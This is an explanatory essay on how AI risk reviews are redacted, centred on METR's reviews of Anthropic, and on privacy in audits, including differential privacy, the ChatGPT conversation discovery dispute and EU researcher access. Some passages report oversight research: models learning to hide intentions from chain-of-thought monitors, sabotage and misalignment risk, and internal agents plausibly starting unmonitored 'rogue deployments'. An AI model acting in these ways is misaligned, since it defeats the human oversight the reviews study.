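In the earlier example, a company promised extra safeguards for any model able to break into five of ten test networks, then redacted the fact that its new model had broken into seven. An outside reviewer would know that result. Under a strict contract, the company could also remove the number from the review and forbid any mention of the removal. Under a looser contract, the reviewer could say that it had seen a redacted result that contradicted the company's promise, so readers would learn the most important fact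 without seeing the number.

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies how capable AI agents are and whether their developers could lose control of them. Its reviews of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, show how such contracts have worked since 2025.

### The first review

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic wrote a report arguing that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. On 20 August it gave METR the full draft and its planned redactions, and asked for public comment on both.

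In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR considered how much Anthropic had redacted, whether its stated reasons held up, whether the cuts struck a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether any were material to METR's disagreements with the report. The cuts were small and marked in the text. They covered how Anthropic filters its data and trains its models, how successive models differ, and the state of its internal research. METR found them justified on balance because the details would plausibly help competitors and would add little to public understanding.

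The only cuts that mattered to METR's assessment concerned estimates of "effective compute", which Anthropic had used to rule out a dramatic jump in capability between models. Effective compute is the amount of computation a developer would have needed to reach the same performance with a fixed set of algorithms. METR agreed that the figures should stay private but recommended that the public version summarise what had been removed, and Anthropic added a summary. METR could not directly verify the estimates, so it was also relying on Anthropic's word.

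The review also changed the report. METR had sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions it wanted to make. Several were about the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. If training penalises a model for writing down bad intentions, the model may learn to stop writing them down, and anyone who monitors its reasoning will be falsely reassured. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. It then revised parts of the report, a correction that no reader of the public version could have prompted.

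METR also wanted to check the answers against the accounts of employees who had not seen them. It had interviewed only one by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. One interview is a weak check, and METR could publish only its questions. Anthropic reviewed the text before publication under its nondisclosure agreement with METR but did not change it.

A reader working alone could see where the cuts were, look up the test results Anthropic had already published, and consult METR's public measurements of how long a task the Claude models could handle. That reader could not get the comparison between generations or the answers about training.

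### Redactions and omissions in spring 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, covered Claude Opus 4.6. This time there were five redactions, each with a footnote. Anthropic gave "intellectual property protection" as the reason for four of them, although METR thought one of the four was only commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave public safety as the reason for the fifth, and METR would have added operational security. METR thought that publishing any of the passages would do Anthropic some harm and that the public would learn little about the risk from them, but that Anthropic could release some information from one of them with little harm.

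More was hidden from readers than the redacted text. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions in private, and METR dropped or softened several objections as a result. In such cases, a reader may learn that METR had an objection and that an answer from Anthropic resolved it, but not what the answer was. METR did not assess whether Anthropic should have published those answers.

However, the review sometimes made the private answers public. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and METR disclosed that the scan had failed on 4 per cent of them. METR also reported that some experiments had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability to carry out hidden tasks. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability and slightly more worried about undetected errors elsewhere in the report.

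Anthropic revised its report during the review, so METR reviewed the versions of 11 February and 3 March separately. METR's second review is more favourable to one of the report's four main claims, which is that a model trained under Anthropic's current practices is unlikely to develop dangerous goals. Anyone can compare the two reviews and see what effect criticism had before publication. In October 2025, readers had only the total numbers of issues, which had fallen from 17 minor and 6 significant to 9 minor and 3 significant.

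METR's confidence rested partly on evidence that was available to everyone. It added that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence for it inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's report alone. Its own test results and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field persuaded it, so an outsider could at least partly follow its reasons. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey, an error that an outsider could not have spotted.

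That report contained no redactions for METR to judge. But according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report relied substantially on test suites, monitoring and a survey that Anthropic had not made public, and METR did not review whether leaving them out was appropriate. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how open a report is.

### One report on four companies

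METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which followed in May, was meant to reduce the companies' control over the text. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start small ones but could not make them highly robust.

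METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company could then have any of its non-public facts removed or made anonymous, and METR wrote the public report from what was left. The companies saw a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and had no right to approve it, though METR made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments.

This made the review meaningfully more independent, but METR is open about its limits. Any company could have withdrawn silently before approving anything, so readers cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left. METR mentioned redactions only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and it acknowledges that companies removed interesting supporting details without any note in the text. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly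 relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

The anonymity probably helped keep all four companies involved, but it gave up much of the pressure that publicity can create. Facial-analysis companies improved after researchers named them and put their error rates side by side. A customer or regulator who reads an anonymous fact in METR's report does not know which company to ask about it. Readers could check the results of tests on public models and developers' published documentation, but they depended on METR for what happened inside the companies.

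### Reviewers inside the company

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for every leading developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the developer kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during and after training. He compared them to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks.

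The promise also covered publication. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would carry information to rivals.

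These are anonymous accounts of bargaining positions, so they don't establish what either company finally agreed to. A developer could also redact some details without breaking the public promises, for example by withholding a number but leaving the evaluator's judgement unchanged. However, another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. In that case, an evaluator may be allowed to publish its conclusion but not its reasons.

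The fear of leaks is reasonable, because an organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's publicly accessible systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case. Neither incident involved a disloyal employee, which is what the companies reportedly feared.

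The proposed remedies could weaken outside reviews. Reuters reports that the parties had discussed having company employees observe the evaluators. For the 2025 review, Anthropic let METR contact employees privately to arrange one-to-one interviews that would check the company's answers, although METR completed only one before publishing. An employee would probably be less candid with a colleague from management in the room.

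Another proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A large enough organisation could work under this rule if it applied only to individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would make a report on four companies nearly impossible. On 22 October METR announced the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents. Other METR staff were still working at Anthropic that week.

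Anthropic described its approach to independent evaluation in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026). It had begun giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to know the technology well and to hold no equity in the company they assess.

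Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). The Japanese headline adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis. Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

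A review published five days later still followed the older terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing. The METR team made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change any conclusions.

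Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (models pursuing aims their makers did not intend) was low as of July. But they thought this was mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

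A developer with a veto let severe criticism through, but nobody outside can tell whether the veto made the reviewers more cautious as they wrote. Without the review, readers of the public report would have thought too well of Anthropic's monitoring, and they could not have discovered this for themselves. They could test the reasoning behind many of METR's objections, but would have to take METR's word about the missing examples.

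### The November assessment

A fortnight later, with far deeper access, METR published its most important findings about Anthropic, which were also the hardest to check. Its staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and involved about fifteen interviews and an examination of data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

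METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. At the very top of the report, METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table lists which important evidence METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without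 revealing the redacted information.

Readers can examine one part of the case, an index that Anthropic uses to combine its models' scores on many tests. METR calculated that scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave figures from 1.1, which is barely any acceleration, to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The difference could mean that Anthropic's own figures had understated its earlier progress, or that it tunes its models to tests less than its rivals do.

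Someone who can see only the released models has less reason to believe in a general acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are consistent with one sudden jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. He thinks the unreleased models make that reading untenable, but only Anthropic and its reviewers can test those models. He also regrets that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow the acceleration. Anyone deciding how urgently to regulate would want to see that analysis.

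METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. This ambiguity makes the secrecy more damaging. A reviewer can report a single test result more or less faithfully, but another team might reasonably interpret ambiguous evidence differently.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, as saying that, from her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, the company appeared to have passed the threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Outsiders can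 form their own view from the policy and METR's conclusions, but they would need the redacted evidence to settle the question.

The reviewers could also compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written internally. In its public report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anthropic's wording was defensible but unhelpful for a number so close to two. Readers had no redaction to make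 them suspicious of it, but outside reviewers are good at finding this kind of problem.

### Why Anthropic withheld the evidence

Anthropic gave two general reasons in its October statement for not publishing everything. Some information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. METR quotes Anthropic's more specific reason for the November redactions, which were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

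That reason concerns the public's interest as well as the company's. If very fast progress is dangerous, teaching Anthropic's rivals how to achieve it could make everyone less safe. But the same cuts also protect Anthropic's lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive counted. The safety argument for secrecy also gets stronger as the findings get more worrying, so it would justify withholding the most when the public most needs to know.

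In October 2025, METR could say what kind of material had been redacted, explain why it mattered little, and base its conclusion on other evidence. In November 2026, the evidence was largely a trade secret itself, because data showing how AI accelerates research also helps show a competitor how to do it. A reviewer can stand in for the public fairly well in the first situation. In the second, readers are mainly choosing whether to trust METR's judgement, although they can check that it has been candid about the uncertainty.

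Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them if the alternative was no assessment. That seems right for one document but less reassuring as a rule for future ones, because a developer that knows reviewers will accept almost any redaction in return for access has little reason to offer better terms.

### The right to say that something is missing

METR's freedom to discuss redactions has varied with each agreement:

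| Publication | Developers' power over the text | What METR told readers about cuts |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Opus 4 and 4.1 | Review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement | Their scope and fairness, and which were material |
| May 2026, four companies | Each approved the use of its own non-public facts; none approved the report | Only those METR considered highly relevant |
| 20 October 2026, misalignment | Veto over the whole review and redaction of any part | That Anthropic had made none in the review |
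| 5 November 2026, research acceleration | Redaction of any non-public information | That they removed most of the best evidence |

A redacted review may be worse than none if the reviewer has no right to say that a cut was material. Readers would see a confident conclusion above some published evidence and assume that the conclusion rested on that evidence. METR's notice kept readers from making that mistake about the November assessment. It also made the redactions news. Bot Mutiny and Brinsa both put them in their headlines, which hurt Anthropic's reputation even though its contract entitled it to the secrecy.

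The notice doesn't replace the evidence. If METR says that a missing figure was important, readers learn how METR weighed it, but a sceptical expert cannot find out whether she would have weighed it the same way. She needs little expertise to judge the test-network example, because seven is more than five, but she would need to see much more of the evidence to judge why a company's research had accelerated.

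Some of this could improve without the company revealing any trade secrets. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, EconoTimes reports. If METR runs a test that another team can repeat on a released model, readers depend less on METR. For evidence that must stay inside the company, a second reviewer could read the same files and write a separate judgement. If the two reviewers agreed without having conferred, that would be stronger evidence than a single team's report.

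### Payment, staffing and access

METR says that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It is funded mainly by donations, including some from foundations and the British government's AI Security Institute, and refuses gifts made by employees of the leading developers or at their direction. A contract with the European AI Office supplies a small part of its income. In August 2026 it reported new commitments of around $71 million over six months. METR's funding makes it more independent of developers than the auditors Illinois will require from 2028, whom developers will choose and pay.

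METR uses large amounts of free model access from the companies. Anthropic supplied this for the November assessment, and METR mostly used it to analyse data. The free access is probably less of a problem than METR's dependence on developers. METR cannot do this kind of work unless a developer lets it in, and only Anthropic can supply what it knows about its own models. Foundation funding does not remove that dependence. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected both the design of the four-company report and its decisions about which redactions to resist.

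In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. The article appeared in September, before Anthropic had announced its terms. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people she was auditing would normally have to withdraw.

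The social ties are a fair concern, and METR's disclosing them does not remove it. But its reviews contain conclusions that no company would have written for itself, such as that the evidence in Anthropic's February report was inadequate. It is also hard to find reviewers with both expertise and distance from the companies in such a small field, a problem that Kemper and Kolkman describe. Readers cannot tell from the published criticism which criticisms METR decided to leave out.

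Gyges is right that a handful of people cannot watch a large company closely. Two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks amounts to about half a year's work by one person. That was enough to answer one question about the pace of research, with wide uncertainty. Verifying every safety commitment Anthropic has made, as Amodei proposed in September, would take many more people and have to continue indefinitely.

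The most serious objection is that outside reviewers lack authority over the companies they review. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors when it dislikes their findings, but METR works at Anthropic by invitation, and Gyges argues that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it has granted. In Bovens's terms, METR supplies information and judgement but cannot oblige the company to answer or impose consequences. If METR found that Anthropic had broken a promise, it would need a regulator, a court, customers or the press to act on the finding. The companies also choose their own evaluators. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic has signed, commits them only to work with independent ones.

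### A parliamentary committee asks for the rest

One such body soon asked to see the evidence. On 27 November 2026 Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions in the November assessment. A week later Pip White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. The letter gives the same reason as before, that the material is commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. It accepts that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and calls this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

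The letter shows that a reviewer can stand in for the public only to a limited extent. Anthropic gave METR information that it then refused to give elected representatives. It may have had a practical reason, since a committee of politicians is probably more likely to leak than a small team working on company computers. But METR had also agreed to let Anthropic redact its report, while a parliamentary committee might insist on deciding what the public should know.

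Legislators have options between refusal and full publication. The committee could appoint a technical adviser to read the evidence at Anthropic's offices and report on whether METR's conclusions followed from it. The Court of Justice of the EU required something similar for disputed trade secrets in credit scoring. In the United States, Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report and whatever else it knows about the acceleration. Anthropic could still argue for confidentiality, but it would no longer decide alone whether legislators may see the evidence.

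## How to report on people without exposing them

If a committee demanded Anthropic's evidence about the pace of its research, the company could publish everything and accept the commercial loss. It can't make that choice about what users have told Claude, because the privacy at stake belongs to the users and the people they wrote about. Even if a user agrees to publication, she can't consent on behalf of the husband she complained about.

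A company can be right to withhold personal data even if it would be happy to publish it. It can also invoke other people's privacy when it mainly wants to keep evidence from its critics, and outsiders usually can't tell which it is doing. They can more easily check whether the company offers to answer the question another way. If a regulator asks a lender how many applicants it refused in each district, the lender can count them without naming anybody, so privacy is a poor reason to refuse.

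### Why removing names is not enough

Even without names, the lender's loan records could identify people by their postcode, sex and date of birth. In a postcode of 5,000 people whose ages span 80 years, there are about 58,000 possible combinations of sex and birth date. If birth dates were spread evenly, more than nine in ten residents would have a combination that nobody else there shared.

Free text is harder to clean because identifying details can be anywhere in it. In August 2006 the internet company AOL released 650,000 users' search queries without their names, and two *New York Times* reporters identified one of the users from her searches. OpenAI (2025) cites the case in a court brief, along with a 2010 article by the legal scholar Paul Ohm on the failures of anonymisation. The case does not show how many of the other users a determined reader could have identified.

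Totals can also expose individuals. If the lender's published count of refusals in a village rises from four to five in a week when only one person applied, neighbours who know she applied can tell that she was refused. Withholding every small total would prevent this, but only if nobody could recover the missing figure by subtracting the published ones from a larger total.

### Differential privacy

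Differential privacy limits how much any one person's entry can affect what the lender publishes. Cynthia Dwork and three other computer scientists introduced it in 2006. A publishing procedure M satisfies it if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ only in one person's entry, and for any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

D could be the lender's real records, and D′ the same records with the woman's result changed from refused to approved. M adds randomness to the figures, and S might be a published figure of 85 refusals or more. The inequality means this result is at most e^ε times as likely with one database as with the other. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε were zero, the published figure could not depend on the records at all, which would make it perfectly private but useless.

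If ε is 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65. Suppose a neighbour thinks there is an even chance that the lender refused the woman. After reading the published figure, he can be at most 62 per cent sure, even if he knows the result of every other application. But differential privacy does not stop him from drawing conclusions from a general pattern. If the figures show that the lender refuses nearly everyone in the eastern districts, he can guess that it refused her too.

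The Laplace method is a standard way to protect a count. The lender adds a random positive or negative number to the count, with numbers near zero the most likely. The probability density of adding x is (1/(2b)) · e^(−|x|/b), where b is the noise scale. One applicant can change the number of refusals by at most one, so the lender sets b to 1/ε, which is 2.

Suppose the true number of refusals is 80, and would be 79 if the lender had approved the woman. For any figure the lender might publish, the distances to 80 and to 79 differ by at most one. The figure's probability density under the two counts therefore differs by a factor of at most e^(1/2), or about 1.65, which is the maximum the definition allows.

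With a scale of 2, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8 refusals, however many people are in the group. In a group of 200 applicants, this puts the refusal rate off by about 1.4 percentage points. In a group of ten, it is off by about 28. The table also gives the variation to expect from chance alone if each applicant has a 40 per cent risk of refusal:

| Applicants in the group | Standard deviation from added noise | Standard deviation from chance |
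|---|---|---|
| 10 | 28 points | 15 points |
| 50 | 5.7 points | 6.9 points |
| 200 | 1.4 points | 3.5 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3 points | 1.5 points |

For the larger groups, the protection hardly hinders an auditor, because she already has to allow for more variation than the noise adds. In groups of fewer than about 33 applicants, the noise is larger than that variation. A published figure of six refusals out of ten, for example, is equally likely whether the lender refused four people or eight. Four refusals would match the rate elsewhere in the east of the city, and eight would be double it.

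Protection therefore reduces accuracy most for small groups, such as speakers of a minority language or people with a rare disability, and an audit often needs to check exactly how a system treats them. The lender could reduce the error for a group of ten to about 3 points by setting ε at 5. But a published figure could then be up to 148 times as likely with one version of the woman's record as with the other, and the neighbour could become 99 per cent sure which version is true.

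Each published table adds to the privacy loss of the people counted in it. If the lender publishes refusals by district, by sex and by age group, each applicant counts in three tables, and the three values of ε add up. To keep the total at 0.5, the lender must triple the noise in each table, which raises the error for a group of 200 to about 4.2 percentage points. If the lender published the same count 100 times with fresh noise each time, a reader could average the figures and recover the true number almost exactly.

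The auditor can avoid this loss of accuracy by reading the ten files herself under a duty of confidentiality. Somebody then has to decide who may read the files and how much to remove from them first, and the people described in them are rarely present to object.

### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The *New York Times* and other news organisations are suing OpenAI in a federal court in New York, partly because they believe ChatGPT reproduces their articles. Users' conversations are the most direct evidence of how often it does. The news organisations proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations in May 2025. They later accepted 20 million, from which OpenAI would remove identifying details. The two sides then disagreed about whether OpenAI had promised to hand over the whole sample or only to search it.

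On 7 November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million. She wrote that the company had not explained why its "exhaustive de-identification" and the existing protective order would not protect its users. She also cited a California case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to produce an entire sample of five million records.

In its December brief asking District Judge Sidney Stein to overturn the order, OpenAI argued that Anthropic had volunteered its sample. OpenAI's main objection was that ChatGPT's users had no part in the lawsuit and no chance to object. OpenAI's software removed names, contact details and identifying numbers, but it was not designed to remove everything private, so a conversation about somebody's immigration status or finances could still contain all its intimate details.

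OpenAI proposed to search the sample for keywords and for word sequences that also appear in the plaintiffs' articles, and to hand over the matches. It calculated from the news organisations' estimates that 0.001 to 0.006 per cent of conversations were specifically relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. The two sides could use programs called classifiers to sort the rest by subject, without anyone having to read them.

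The news organisations (News Plaintiffs, 2025) had already dismissed the privacy argument as "simply a pretext" for withholding evidence. They argued that under the protective order only a select group bound to confidentiality would see the conversations, and that nobody in that group had given cause for concern in two years of litigation. They also denied having conceded that nearly all the sample was irrelevant. OpenAI's own research suggested that 14 to 24 per cent of users looked for the kinds of information newspapers also publish, such as information about people, current events and recipes.

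Wang called the privacy concerns sincere but declined to change her order. According to OpenAI's brief, she considered even conversations without copied articles relevant, because OpenAI's defence relies partly on how people use ChatGPT for other things. This is a good reason to let the other side examine more than the conversations in which OpenAI's search found copying. If OpenAI wants to argue that copying is rare, its opponents need a way to check the rest. A search for matching words could also miss a close paraphrase.

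Noise added to protect users, with a standard deviation of 2.8, would barely change a count of 200 conversations, let alone 1,200, but statistics alone would not have settled the dispute. The news organisations need the actual words to show that ChatGPT copied an article, and they need to see some conversations to judge whether a classifier has labelled them correctly. The court might have protected users better by having a neutral expert read the full sample and pass on only the relevant conversations, though the two sides would probably have argued over which ones were relevant.

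OpenAI's best argument was about unequal treatment. The *Times* had successfully resisted handing over its own records of using OpenAI's models, partly by invoking the legal privilege that protects reporters. OpenAI asked why ChatGPT users' private material shouldn't be protected too. Part of the reason is that most users have no such privilege. But the *Times* also had its own lawyers to argue for it, while the users depended on OpenAI, which had its own reasons for keeping the conversations from the plaintiffs.

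Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his finding that Wang had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the material. OpenAI had relied on a precedent about wiretapped calls, but Stein thought users had a weaker privacy interest than people whose calls the government had recorded, because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI, which kept them in the normal course of business. That is true, but a person who tells a chatbot about a debt has not agreed to let a newspaper's lawyers read about it.

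### When de-identification removes the evidence

OpenAI had produced the sample on 15 December, while Stein was still considering its objection. In a later motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say the company used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, or about 950 per conversation. *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs 'mindboggling,' US judge says* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that Wang told the company in January to redo the work quickly and redact less. OpenAI delivered a new version on 22 January, about a week before evidence gathering ended. The news organisations complain that even this version hides some of their names and web addresses, which makes it harder to search for their articles.

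In its December brief, OpenAI warned that its software left too much private material in place, and five days later it produced a version with so much missing that the judge called the data "unusable". The company may have wanted to protect users in the only way left after it failed to stop the order, or it may have been trying to obstruct. Either way, heavy redaction, like heavy noise, protects people by making the evidence less informative. The software also could not reliably distinguish a newspaper's name that might identify a user from one that was evidence of copying.

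Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that on 9 March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations, from before the company introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing copyrighted books and articles. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that the parties were to discuss privacy safeguards at a confidential settlement conference. The users who had those conversations therefore could not find out what safeguards the parties had proposed.

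In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI. They say the company had already de-identified 78 million of these conversations for its own tests while telling the court how hard it would be to prepare 20 million. They also say OpenAI told them in May that this dataset had been open to their inspection since April 2025. If so, OpenAI had spent months citing privacy to resist handing over data that its opponents could already have examined. This is the strongest sign in the case that the company used privacy as an excuse, although it may have lost track of its own files. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (2026) summarises the company's reply. OpenAI denies that it blocked the gathering of evidence and says it spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on it. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion by early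 December.

The motion also concerns conversations that OpenAI deleted. In May 2025 Wang ordered the company to keep all conversations it would otherwise delete. In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI objects that the order covered conversations users had chosen to erase, and says it fought to restore their control. The news organisations reply that OpenAI broke the order and had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample, about 5 per cent, because it had deleted the originals. Users may have excellent reasons to erase conversations, but if people who use ChatGPT to get round a paywall erase theirs more often than others do, the remaining sample will understate the copying.

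OpenAI says it has complied with the order for the 20 million conversations and that its access controls are designed to stop the *Times* from copying or printing irrelevant ones. Such controls reduce the risk of a leak, but a stranger can still read the conversations. The data is also available only for this litigation, so a researcher studying how ChatGPT talks to suicidal teenagers could not use it.

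### Researchers' access under European law

Such a researcher can seek data under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It gives vetted researchers access to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU, about a tenth of its population, so that they can study systemic risks. These risks include illegal content and harm to minors, elections and fundamental rights.

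Researchers apply to the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the platform is established. According to *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, a guide from the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, the data they request must be limited in scope, and necessary and proportionate to the research. Researchers must also show that they can keep personal data secure, and must publish their results free of charge.

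A platform can ask the coordinator to amend a request if the platform does not have the data, or if access would seriously weaken its security or its protection of confidential information, particularly trade secrets. It must then propose another way to meet the request. The coordinator considers users' privacy when deciding whether the researchers and their safeguards are good enough, and the platform cannot object separately on that ground. The people in the records therefore don't have to rely on the platform to represent their interests. The court in New York did something similar, but only after OpenAI and its opponents had spent months arguing over what users' privacy required.

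The Act became law in 2022, but researchers could not request non-public data until the Commission had written detailed rules. It adopted them on 1 July 2025, and they took effect on 29 October as Delegated Regulation 2025/2050, according to *Technical conditions and procedures under which providers of very large online platforms*, a notice from Bulgaria's communications regulator, CRC. The European Commission's *Commission adopts delegated act on data access under the Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that the rules cover data formats and documentation as well as the procedure. Outsiders who receive millions of records without full documentation may misread them. The news organisations in New York report being told that OpenAI had no document explaining all the fields in its conversation logs.

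Results so far are hard to judge because figures on how many requests the coordinators have approved are not readily available. Researchers who took part in an 18-month pilot programme with the Commission and national coordinators warn in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) that "significant barriers remain in practice". Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS gave a conference keynote on Article 40 nearly a year after the rules took effect. In his notes on the talk, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act in Search Engine* (2026), Bruns calls the provision helpful but "not a perfect solution".

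Neither the Act nor the 2025 rules define "data". In *Regulating a floating signifier*, Annabell (2026) argues, according to a summary, that platforms exploit this gap by treating "data" as ready-made sets of aggregated, anonymised figures. Such figures are safer for users and may be enough to study how often a platform recommends a certain kind of video. They are much less useful to someone who needs to read what people wrote or study a group too small to be visible in the totals.

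AI developers may soon face the same argument. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). According to Bruns, ChatGPT counts as a search engine because it now includes search functions and the Digital Services Act has no category for very large AI services. The designation should eventually let vetted researchers request OpenAI's data under Article 40. If they asked to examine how ChatGPT answers medical questions in Maltese, for example, there might be so few users that statistics with strong privacy protection would hide the errors, while the conversations themselves could identify the people asking.

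## Whether a proof can replace disclosure

Noise and redaction protect people by making published information less exact. With a cryptographic proof, a developer can publish an exact claim about secret material, and anyone can check the claim without seeing the material. The lender could prove that it judged the woman by the same rule as everyone else without revealing the rule. Kroll and colleagues proposed this for official decisions in 2017, when nobody could produce such proofs for a large AI model. By November 2026, researchers could produce them for a model with 400 billion parameters, though with important limits.

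### Committing to a secret rule

The lender starts with a commitment. It writes its rule in a file, m, picks a long random number, r, and publishes

c = H(m, r)

H is a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Anyone who has m and r can compute c. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from c, or to find a second file that gives the same string.

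The lender therefore cannot change its rule later without getting caught. If a court demands the rule, the lender must hand over m and r, and the court can recompute the string. Even a slightly different threshold would produce a completely different string.

The random number r keeps the rule secret. Suppose a competitor knows everything about the rule except the threshold, a whole number from 300 to 850. Without r, the competitor could compute the string for all 551 possible rules and see which one matched c. If r is 256 bits long, the competitor would also have to guess r, which has more than 10⁷⁷ possible values.

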